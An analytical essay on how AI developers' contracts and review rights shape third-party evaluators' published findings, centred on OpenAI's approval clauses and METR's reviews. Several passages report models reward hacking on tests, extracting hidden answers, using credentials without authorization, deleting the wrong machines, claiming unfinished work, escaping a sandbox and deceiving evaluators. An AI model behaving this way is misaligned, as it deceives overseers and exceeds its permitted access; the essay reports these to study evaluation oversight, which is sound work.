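# Do AI developers who pay their evaluators get privileged ways to correct the findings?

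## What a correction channel is and how one-sided correction biases results

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, let outside organizations test those models, mostly before release. These third-party evaluators either run their own tests or review the developer's safety claims. Many depend on the developer for a fee, free computing time, early access to the model, or the commission for the test. Credit rating agencies collect fees from the sellers of the bonds they rate, and people have long asked whether paying gives those sellers a say in the ratings. AI testing now raises a similar question, which is whether developers who pay for, supply or commission a test can change unwelcome findings in ways that their rivals, their critics and the public cannot.

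A correction channel is any way to get a finding changed, held back or annotated, before or after publication. Examples include a letter to the editor and a contract clause that lets a company read a draft report and strike sentences from it. Correction is asymmetric when one party can get errors fixed, or findings changed, more easily than others can.

A correction channel for the company under test is useful because evaluators make mistakes, and the company is often best placed to spot them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says in its report on third-party assessments that repeating a test often reveals coding errors, biased scoring, or results that swing with small changes in the wording of a prompt. It adds that a developer's own staff know their systems in depth. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists faults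 that push a score in either direction. The score comes out too high if the model earns credit through a shortcut without doing the task (reward hacking) or met the questions during training (contamination). It comes out too low if a task has a missing file or the harness (the software around a model that gives it tools and memory) is weak.

These faults can be large. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a task takes humans if the model can complete it with a given reliability. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, and excluding those reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. Anyone with a chance to influence judgments about which successes count has real power over the result, even if every argument they make is sound.

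In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access. In October Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Two days later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive such access and would publish its results. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. The terms of publication are therefore still in dispute, and the developers are in a much stronger position than the evaluators. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations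 for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that the leading developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what reaches the public.

### What evaluators do and what they sign

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. People use the scores to compare models. Red-team vendors have their staff try to get past a model's safeguards as a malicious user would, and report what worked. Evaluation organizations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio design their own tests of dangerous abilities or deceptive behavior, and some also examine how a company reasons from its evidence to the conclusion that a model is safe.

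Evaluators usually sign a nondisclosure agreement before they see an unreleased model, promising not to share confidential information. The agreement's definition of "confidential" largely determines what they can publish. If it covers only the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and training methods, an evaluator can publish almost any finding. If it also covers the unreleased model's outputs, the test results are confidential, and the evaluator needs permission to publish them.

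Many readers never open the evaluator's report. They read the system card, a document the developer publishes with a model, which often includes the developer's own summary of the outside tests.

### Seven powers over a finding

A company may hold any of the following, alone or in combination.

- Seeing the finding first. Pre-publication review gives the company a chance to read a finding before the public does.
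- Contesting it. The company can tell the evaluator that a number or a claim is wrong, and why.
- Delaying it. A review period, a slow reply or a late signature can hold up publication.
- Redacting it. A redaction right is a power to remove specified non-public information from a report.
- Vetoing it. An approval right is a contractual power to stop publication, which goes well beyond a chance to comment. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contain one.
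- Withdrawing. The company can leave an evaluation or pull its model from a ranking. In a silent exit it does so without the public learning that it ever took part.
- Writing the summary. The company can choose which findings to put first and what to say around them.

Contesting is the power that most plainly serves accuracy, and seeing a draft early helps too, since a company can point out an error before it spreads. But contesting can conflict with the need to keep test questions secret. Evaluators withhold many questions because a developer who sees them might train on them, by accident or otherwise. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give this as the reason OpenAI's o3 model took only the "semi-private" part of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark and never the fully hidden part. A developer has to see a question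 to show that it is broken, and the question is then less useful for testing that developer's models.

Delaying publication improves accuracy only while the findings are being checked. After that, it just lets customers buy the model before they can read the findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) therefore suggests limiting how long the developer has to point out factual errors and leaving editorial control with the evaluator.

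Redaction doesn't make findings more accurate, but it can protect information that developers have good reason to hide. Bucknall and colleagues include model weights, training methods and the details of safeguards, which an attacker could use. The important question is whether developers can remove anything else. Under limits that Anthropic's chief executive proposed, and that Charnock and colleagues largely adopt, a developer could remove security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or third-party material, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavorable. The evaluator could also tell readers whether a redaction was material to its conclusions. This disclosure probably protects readers more than the limits on redaction do, because "commercially sensitive" is vague and could easily cover a bad test result.

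A veto is much harder to defend on grounds of accuracy. If the company can show that a finding is false, the evaluator has every reason to correct it, so a veto matters only when the evaluator remains unconvinced. Even if the evaluator is wrong, suppression is a poor remedy. Kalkar and colleagues would send such disputes to a separate expert panel and leave unresolved ones visible in the record. Charnock and colleagues think a right of exit, which lets the developer block publication, might persuade more companies to take part, provided that the public still learns the purpose and dates of the engagement. That may be true, but having more evaluations is no reason to trust the ones that are published.

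Control of the summary is the easiest power to overlook because a company can use it to reframe a finding, which means changing its emphasis, tone or context without changing the facts. For example, the result of a hypothetical test could be summarized as "the model resisted 97 percent of attacks" or as "three attacks in a hundred succeeded, including one that works on nearly any request", and a fact-checker would pass both.

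### Four ties between developer and evaluator

Fees are the most familiar tie between evaluators and developers. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues describe the usual worry in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, which is that an evaluator who needs repeat business from AI companies has an incentive to produce favorable assessments. They also concede that much of the necessary expertise and data is in the private sector, so cutting the tie altogether would have drawbacks. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) add in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that evaluators may sell other services to the companies they test. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of third-party evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions that cover pay contingent on results and recusal where there is a conflict of interest. A ban on contingent pay deals with the crudest case but leaves evaluators with an incentive to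 please the developer in order to win the next contract.

Running a large model through thousands of long tasks is expensive, so an evaluator without free computing credits may have to run fewer tests or none. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over a test's design from authority over the resources it runs on. It treats a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, since no provider can withdraw it at will, and a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. In the twelve African evaluation projects it studied, evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure never reached more than partial independence. The distinction is useful, though the sample is small and the result is partly built into the definition, which counts secure infrastructure as a component of independence.

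The need for access to unreleased models can influence an evaluator who accepts no money. Access dependence is an evaluator's reliance on a company for models, data or computing credits, whether or not the company pays. A researcher who fears losing access has a motive to avoid certain findings, even if nobody makes a threat. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written from the evaluator's perspective, warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack the access or resources they need. Payment rules do little to reduce this dependence. Anthropic sensibly holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate, but evaluators embedded at Anthropic would still depend on the company for their place there.

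Ownership or commissioning is the earliest tie. A company that orders a benchmark may own the questions, hold the answers, and decide who else may use them. It can also choose when to order an evaluation, and Charnock and colleagues point out that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. That choice affects the findings before anyone argues about the wording of a report.

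A company can pay an evaluator without gaining any right to change its report, or pay nothing and get a veto in exchange for access. Some tests have no tie to the tested companies at all. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark study by employees of the software company Iterate.ai, ranked eleven AI systems from other vendors. Iterate.ai paid the full $245.99 cost of running them and accepted no credits or early access. No vendor heard about the study beforehand or had a chance to reply, so all were equally unable to correct a mistake in advance. Even without payment from the tested companies, the study had a conflict of interest, because Iterate.ai sells enterprise AI in competition with several of them.

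### How accurate corrections produce a biased score

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a test always misses a model's true score by *e* points, and is as likely to be too high as too low. Over many tests the errors cancel. Now give the developer a look at the drafts. A share *p* of the errors that hurt the developer gets fixed, because its staff look for them. A share *q* of the errors that flatter it gets fixed, because someone happens to notice. Half of all errors are flattering, and a fraction 1 − *q* of those survive, each adding *e* points. The other half are harmful, and a fraction 1 − *p* of those survive, each subtracting *e* points. On average the published score is off by

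*e*(1 − *q*)/2 − *e*(1 − *p*)/2 = *e*(*p* − *q*)/2.

If errors are 4 points and nobody fixes the flattering ones (*q* = 0), a developer with a good correction channel (*p* = 0.9) gains 1.8 points on average, while a rival with a poor one (*p* = 0.2) gains 0.4. Two equally good models then end up 1.4 points apart, even though every correction was accurate.

This bias is hard to see because the corrections improve each report. They reduce the average squared error from 16 to 8.8 for the well-connected developer, but only to 14.4 for its rival. The well-connected developer's individual scores are closer to the truth, but their average is further from it. More testing doesn't help, because over a hundred independent tests the random error in that average shrinks to about a quarter of a point while the bias stays at 1.8.

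An evaluator might respond by looking for errors that favor the company as hard as the company looks for errors that hurt it, but this helps less than one would hope.

| Developer | Harmful errors fixed | Average bias if no flattering errors are fixed | Average bias if 90% of flattering errors are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good correction channel | 90% | +1.8 | 0 |
| Poor correction channel | 20% | +0.4 | −1.4 |
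| Gap between equal models | | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The favored developer's score is now right on average, but the rival's is too low, and the gap between them is unchanged. An evaluator can remove the imbalance between kinds of error with its own checks. But as long as it treats flattering errors the same way for every developer, the imbalance between developers ends only when rivals have an equal chance to get harmful errors fixed.

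Letting a developer withdraw results produces a similar bias, even if no score is edited. If the errors are still 4 points and nobody corrects them, but the developer suppresses half of the tests that came out too low, then two thirds of the published scores are too high and one third are too low. On average, the published scores are about 1.3 points too high. Dave and colleagues include a similar bias in their simulation of the AI evaluation market. To mimic how scores reach the public, they set each published score to the highest measurement so far, so random noise can raise a score but never lower it.

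Real errors vary in size, and nobody outside the process knows *p* or *q*. It is also not always clear which errors favor the developer. A high score on a public leaderboard is good for the developer, but a high score on a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may lead to costly safeguards or a delayed launch. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on drawing out its models' best performance, and asks those who measure capability to run at least a baseline through its own coding tool, Codex. This corrects scores that are too low, which could help OpenAI in a comparison with rivals but works against its short-term interest in a test for dangerous abilities. The direction of the bias therefore has to come from the facts of each case, not from the formula.

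### Five tests for each case

An account of who pays an evaluator should cover credits, access and commissions as well as fees, because an evaluator who takes no money may still have a lot to lose.

If a company gets to read a draft weeks before anyone else, it can contest a finding, prepare a reply or write its own summary while its critics don't yet know the finding exists.

After a company reviews a draft, the evaluator might fix a broken question, remove a trade secret or soften an adjective. Only the first of these is a correction. It also matters whether most of the changes favored the company, though even if they did, the draft might simply have been too harsh.

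In a ranking, the other companies may not have had the same chance to correct the findings. For a report on a single model, the people without that chance are critics who think the evaluator was too lenient, and they usually see nothing until publication.

A dated correction note, a marked redaction or a published disagreement lets readers judge a change for themselves. When drafts stay confidential and the final text shows no sign of revision, outsiders can often learn from a contract that a company had power over the finding, but not whether the company ever used it.

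## OpenAI's contracts with outside safety testers

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with organizations that test its models before release. METR, which has tested several OpenAI models under nondisclosure agreements, has disclosed some of what it cut from its reports after OpenAI read the drafts. Outsiders can therefore compare the powers that the contracts give OpenAI with at least some of its use of them.

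OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative. The tester is a "Supplier" in some places and a "Researcher" in others, so the excerpts probably come from different agreements and may not all apply to the same organization.

### What the contracts let OpenAI stop

One clause lets testers use their work for noncommercial research and publication, but they must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. OpenAI must also review the text and approve it in writing before publication.

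This clause applies broadly because the definition of confidential information covers OpenAI's unreleased models, everything those models produce, and anything a tester creates or discovers by using them. A separate confidentiality clause covers all the tester's work product and the terms of the agreement. Until OpenAI made the terms public, a tester bound by that clause would have needed permission to tell readers that OpenAI had a right of approval.

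Releasing the model loosens these limits, but how much depends on the contract. Under the publication clause, a model stops counting as non-public once OpenAI releases it to the general public, but the tester still needs written approval for every publication. Under another excerpt, researchers can publish noncommercial findings about the generally available version without approval, and most other information stops being confidential after two years unless it is a trade secret.

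Even the generous version leaves OpenAI in control of many test results after launch. Testers often work on early snapshots of a model, or on "helpful-only" versions that OpenAI has trained to answer any request, however harmful. The public never gets those versions, so results from them still need OpenAI's approval. These results are some of the most important for safety because they show what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

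None of the excerpts sets a deadline for OpenAI to answer or limits its reasons for refusing. The complete agreements may do both, but OpenAI has not published them.

### Payment and approval

OpenAI offers to compensate all its third-party assessors with direct payment, subsidized use of its models, or both. Some decline, depending on their organization's philosophy. OpenAI promises that no payment is contingent on an assessment's results. It doesn't disclose the amounts or who accepted.

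Testers who take no payment can still be subject to OpenAI's review. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and tokens, and OpenAI still had to approve METR's reports. OpenAI's power to stop publication therefore seems to come from its control of unreleased models and information, though a fee may give a tester one more reason not to resist that power.

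### What OpenAI asked METR to change

METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. In a comment on the web forum LessWrong, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted from the report:

- details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist"
- some of the longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1.

Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

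The checklist is probably the most important of these cuts. It was a set of questions for OpenAI, and METR says in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers increased its confidence that its measurements were not misleading. The redaction may not have changed METR's conclusion, but it left readers with less of the evidence for it.

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the next OpenAI model it tested, shows why developers should have some way to correct an evaluator. Partway through the work, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version under test and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. No outsider could have known this. METR based its main results on data it collected after the warning, which came two days before it sent OpenAI a draft.

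METR also checked its own results for errors in both directions. It reviewed successful runs for cheating and reclassified 14 as failures, which cut the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. It also reviewed failed runs and found seven faulty tasks, and dropping them would have raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR kept those tasks in its headline figure and warned that looking for faulty tasks only among failures is highly biased. A developer would have every reason to suggest this kind of one-sided correction, and METR handled it well.

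In October 2025 METR published its review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI had retrained the model for dangerous tasks in biology and hacking to find out whether a malicious user could push it to "High" capability, a danger level defined in OpenAI's safety policy. METR reviewed this method. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that would draw out more of the model's dangerous abilities or add tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out in 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

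METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted only eight in its table, apparently because it gave OpenAI partial credit for one of the urgent recommendations, which was to set clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached High capability.

OpenAI's one material edit concerned this recommendation. METR's draft mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version that METR had seen. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. METR removed it and described the edit in a footnote.

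The edit fits the stated purpose of the review and left METR's criticism in place. In the published text, METR still notes that OpenAI had not published clear criteria and that, when METR raised the matter again, OpenAI cited internal thresholds that it did not share. But the edit may have helped OpenAI, because it removed evidence on the point where METR was least satisfied. Readers can see that METR wanted more from OpenAI, but not what OpenAI had changed between the draft and the final paper.

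METR's June 2026 note on GPT-5.6 Sol describes OpenAI's powers in nearly the same words as its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR reports that OpenAI's communications and legal teams required review and approval of the note. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about safety. METR made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review. However, it warns that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

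That right may well have extended to METR's main conclusion, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. METR's own measurements were too uncertain to settle the question, so it relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

The veto mainly makes a missing report hard to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether nobody tested the model or OpenAI refused permission to publish. A reassuring report can still be true under a veto. If METR found little risk and OpenAI changed nothing, METR would have published the same conclusion without the veto. But the veto also gives OpenAI leverage over the wording of a draft. METR's statement that it changed nothing important after the review is credible, especially since it disclosed the gpt-oss edit, but outsiders can't tell from it whether METR wrote more cautiously because it knew the review was coming.

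None of these reports reached a conclusion that would obviously have stopped a launch. They are good evidence that OpenAI tolerates embarrassing findings about a model's behavior and criticism of its own methods. They are much weaker evidence of what it would do with a finding of catastrophic risk, and if it had ever blocked a report of one, that report might not be among those available to review.

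### METR's findings in OpenAI's system card

METR used its usual software tasks to try to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but the model kept cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same simple agent harness, ReAct.

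The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

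OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) links to METR's report and gives a summary clearly marked as OpenAI's own. The summary keeps the main criticism, that the detected cheating rate was unusually high and METR did not consider the result robust. It also reports METR's judgment about automated AI research. But it omits all three estimates and the comparison with every other public model METR had tested on that harness.

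Some of what OpenAI left out was in its favor. Its summary omits METR's comment that OpenAI's detection and reporting of the model's misbehavior was a reassuring sign, because it suggested that OpenAI would catch more worrying tendencies too. The summary also omits METR's warning that if future models misbehaved much less, they might just have learned to evade detection.

OpenAI also added its own explanation, that the cheating may reflect "improved instruction following" and training intended to make the model more persistent. Persistence training is a plausible cause, and OpenAI's internal experiments also point to it. Better instruction following is a strange explanation, because METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task forbids. METR had suggested that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect cheating rates. OpenAI introduces its explanation with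 "we believe", but a hurried reader could still attribute it to METR.

This is mild reframing. OpenAI was open about the problem, and elsewhere in the card it describes the model deleting the wrong virtual machines, using credentials without authorization, and claiming work it had not done. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* credits OpenAI for this. The card also includes a result from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, which detected attempted cheating in 12 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples in its hacking tests, compared with 15 percent for GPT-5.5. So METR's finding about cheating may not hold in every kind of test.

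Still, OpenAI's summary falls short of a standard the company had recently recommended to others. In its May 2026 playbook for third-party evaluations, OpenAI used METR's work on GPT-5.4 to argue that readers should be able to see how much an estimate depends on how cheating is treated. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of cheating changed the estimate more than twentyfold, but OpenAI's summary gives no figures.

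The omission probably did little harm, because METR had published its own account. Both Transformer and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported the range of 11.3 to over 270 hours. Without METR's account, readers would have had only OpenAI's version.

### What other testers disclose

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, generally asks for fair market value for its work, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluations. The norms mention redacting sensitive information but not whether a developer can approve or block a report. However, Apollo's report on OpenAI's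 o1 model is among the work that OpenAI lists as having appeared after its review.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a page that lists its evaluations, gives only one finding on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is that Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it used for comparison. OpenAI's card reports the same finding in much more detail. For instance, the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The card also includes Apollo's caveat that the model may simply have become less open about what it noticed. These two accounts are not enough to show whether OpenAI changed the emphasis of Apollo's work.

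Apollo's wider record suggests that charging fees doesn't stop an evaluator from reporting bad news. Apollo said publicly that it had declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in more strategic deception than any leading model it had studied before.

Irregular, a security company that tests whether models can hack real systems, makes a better comparison because it published a full account. The figures in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* match those in the system card. The model solved 19 of 197 challenges against current software and hardware, 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, and all 22 of the shorter tasks. The wording differs in several places:

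- Irregular judged the model slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, while OpenAI's summary has "on-par or slightly stronger".
- In the card, a flaw that the model found in a widely used database lets read-only users change and delete data. Irregular explains that an attacker could also run operating-system commands with the database server's privileges, which can mean complete compromise of the database.
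- In the card, a flaw in mobile phones lets a malicious app read other apps' private data. In Irregular's account the app can also modify or delete their files.
- Irregular describes how the model broke out of a restricted software environment by studying a bug fix that the developers had not yet released. It succeeded within five hours of the fix entering the code, and four days before users could install it. The card does not include this case.

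All four differences make the model look less dangerous. This may be innocent, as OpenAI may have worked from an early draft or shortened a long report. It also kept Irregular's findings about the model's limitations and its point that GPT-5.5 had found the most severe flaws too. OpenAI doesn't obviously gain by understating a model's hacking ability, which is useful to paying customers who defend networks. But the milder wording is consistent with OpenAI's decision to classify the model below its highest level of cyber risk.

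Irregular thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing and states that the two worked together. Its report does not mention fees or any right for OpenAI to review the text. OpenAI again discloses more, as it lists Irregular's earlier assessment of GPT-5 among the publications it reviewed.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for biological risks, has the clearest published rules of the four. It asks some companies to cover its costs, accepts no funding for other engagements, and promises to state in every public report which arrangement applies. Developers can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they may not redact unfavorable findings. SecureBio publishes its own reports so that companies cannot take its findings out of context.

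It had good reason to do so with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused only 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, whereas the best models refuse over 90 percent. OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work doesn't include this result. SecureBio ran the test after the model's limited release in June, so the figure may have come too late for the original card, but OpenAI added other material to the card in August.

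SecureBio's rules seem to conflict with OpenAI's published contract terms, which require written approval and don't exempt unfavorable findings. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms, or it may be relying on OpenAI not to use its full rights.

| Tester | What it discloses about fees | What it discloses about developer review | Its own account of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Takes none, but uses free access and tokens | OpenAI had to approve the text | Detailed note |
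| Apollo Research | Generally asks for market-rate fees | Nothing in its published norms | One-sentence finding |
| Irregular | Nothing in its report | Nothing in its report | Detailed report |
| SecureBio | Asks some companies to cover costs | Developers may flag confidential information | Summary and full report |

The public learns least about red-team vendors. Four private organizations, which OpenAI doesn't name, spent more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get past GPT-5.6's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch, but doesn't say how many there were or how serious they were. OpenAI reports that UK AISI, which also looked for universal jailbreaks, found them for hacking tasks in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected further testing to find more.

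These two accounts are compatible, because fixing the attacks that testers report does not prevent new ones. But anyone who read only about the private vendors would be much more reassured. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's promise about contingent pay covers these vendors, because OpenAI makes the promise for third-party assessments and treats red teaming as a separate activity.

### OpenAI's case for approving reports

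OpenAI defends its right of approval on grounds of confidentiality and factual accuracy. The confidentiality argument is strong. Good tests may require access to a model without safeguards or to the model's raw reasoning, and a company will share these more readily if it can check that a report doesn't leak them. METR agrees that companies should be able to share technical details with evaluators without those details spreading further, and calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive information.

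However, the contract gives OpenAI much more control than it needs to protect secrets. The published clause lets OpenAI withhold approval from the entire text, rather than only remove secrets from it, and the definition of confidential information includes the tester's own findings. The difficulty of listing every possible secret in advance might justify broad protection for technical details, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needs control over a tester's conclusions about risk.

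The accuracy argument is weaker, because a company can contest an error without a veto. It also makes the review broader than METR expected, which was a check for confidential information only. "Factual accuracy" could seem to cover even whether a model's success was genuine or a cheat, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the result was either 11 hours or 270, depending on the answer. A company that can refuse approval until it agrees with the facts can therefore also influence the conclusion.

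OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluation reports describe the claim they test, the system and its safeguards, the budget, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and the checks for misleading results. These recommendations are "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", but the playbook doesn't address who decides whether a concern is serious enough or whether the developer may block a report. In August 2026, after models had reached real websites and online services during tests by Irregular and UK AISI, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its approach to third-party testing. The topics it listed include internet access, lowered safeguards, monitoring and incident reporting, but not publication rights.

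## METR, an evaluator that takes no payment but depends on access

METR takes no money from AI companies but needs their help for much of its work. This makes it a good test of whether developers get their power over findings by paying for them. If they do, they should have no such power over METR's findings. METR has described in some detail what Anthropic, OpenAI and others could do to its reports.

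### Where METR gets its money and its access

METR relies on donations. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED. A contract to advise the European AI Office brings in a small part of its income. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't accept donations that employees of the leading ones make or direct. The rule on employees prevents those companies' founders and senior staff from supporting METR with their own money.

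AI companies do give METR free tokens, the small units of text by which developers measure and bill the use of a model. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the gift covers more than the cost of testing the giver's models. One could reasonably call this payment in kind. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits in a single investigation at OpenAI in August 2026.

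Still, METR could probably have afforded those credits. According to METR's *Updates*, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, and $400,000 is less than one percent of that. It could not have bought a look at OpenAI's internal records, or the use of a model that OpenAI had not released. METR lists fifteen reports on the abilities of particular models, and it produced twelve of them in partnership with the developers. (The other three cover Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.)

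METR also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Refusing fees does not remove every conflict. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 had discussed a job there and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

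### The review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

METR's list of publications includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in just over a year. The May 2026 review has the best-documented history of drafts and changes.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that a model that can do research without people could greatly speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI.

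Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five people chose an answer other than "unlikely", the most skeptical option, which meant a chance below 50 percent. Anthropic contacted them, concluded that they had been thinking of another threshold or had since become more pessimistic about the model, and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

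Anthropic had miscounted by one person. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that one of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR this in correspondence, adding that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would be more accurate to report that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up.

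The follow-up was a small case of one-sided correction. Anthropic went back to the five people whose answers implied more risk but not to the eleven whose answers implied less, some of whom may also have misread the question. METR called this a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

The review took two months, and Anthropic saw METR's criticism at several stages:

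- March 6: Anthropic gave METR a non-public supplement to the risk report, and the review began.
- March 25: METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements.
- April 14: METR sent a draft of the review.
- April 27: METR sent two versions of the finished review.
- May 8: METR published both versions.

Anthropic therefore knew about METR's objections 44 days before the public did.

METR wrote two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to revise the risk report in response. The original review covers the report as it stood on April 27, and the updated review covers the report as METR expected it to look after the changes. The updated review drops two criticisms. One was about the miscounted answer, which METR had rated a "significant issue", its term for a fault that introduces real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the key conclusion. The other, a minor issue,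 was that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but Anthropic left out "modest" when it reported the result, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

Four significant and three minor issues remained, and METR reached the same verdict in both versions. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. METR relied instead on outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research after months of public use. Using only the evidence in the risk report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

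The updated version is still more favorable to Anthropic. In its summary, METR reports no issues with Anthropic's presentation of the evidence, whereas in the original summary it listed the miscount as a significant issue. Someone who read only the updated version would have to find a footnote or an appendix to learn about the missing answer.

An evaluator can fairly drop a criticism once a company has fixed the fault, but METR dropped this one earlier because it expected a fix. It promised a further review if Anthropic's actual changes materially affected METR's opinions, and it recommends that readers use the original version. If METR had published only the updated review, Anthropic's early look at the criticism would have let it remove an embarrassing error from the main findings before the public heard of it. Because both versions are available, readers can see the error and the promised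 correction.

METR (2026) had done much the same in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage human work. It reviewed both the public version of February 11 and a version that Anthropic had sent it on March 3, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match the later one.

Anthropic saw METR's May review early and could also veto its publication. Under the two organizations' nondisclosure agreement, the review had to pass a prepublication check at Anthropic, mainly to redact sensitive information. METR could have told readers about any redactions, but Anthropic made none. It had the general veto because METR was still piloting the process. Anthropic did not use the veto, even though METR had called the company's evidence inadequate.

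This veto was less dangerous than OpenAI's right of approval over METR's model evaluations because Anthropic allowed METR to talk publicly about the review throughout the process. If Anthropic had blocked publication, outsiders could have known that the review existed and asked what had happened to it.

### From a veto to a redaction right

METR wanted future publication reviews to cover only redactions, and by October 2026 it seems to have got this from Anthropic. Six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices, and Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company could not veto their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same account and adds that Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and that the company decides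 what belongs in them.

The same terms probably applied to METR's review of one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, because METR published it on October 20, five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement. On November 5 METR published two more documents about Anthropic. The terms stated at the start of both allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information but did not include a veto. They also allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

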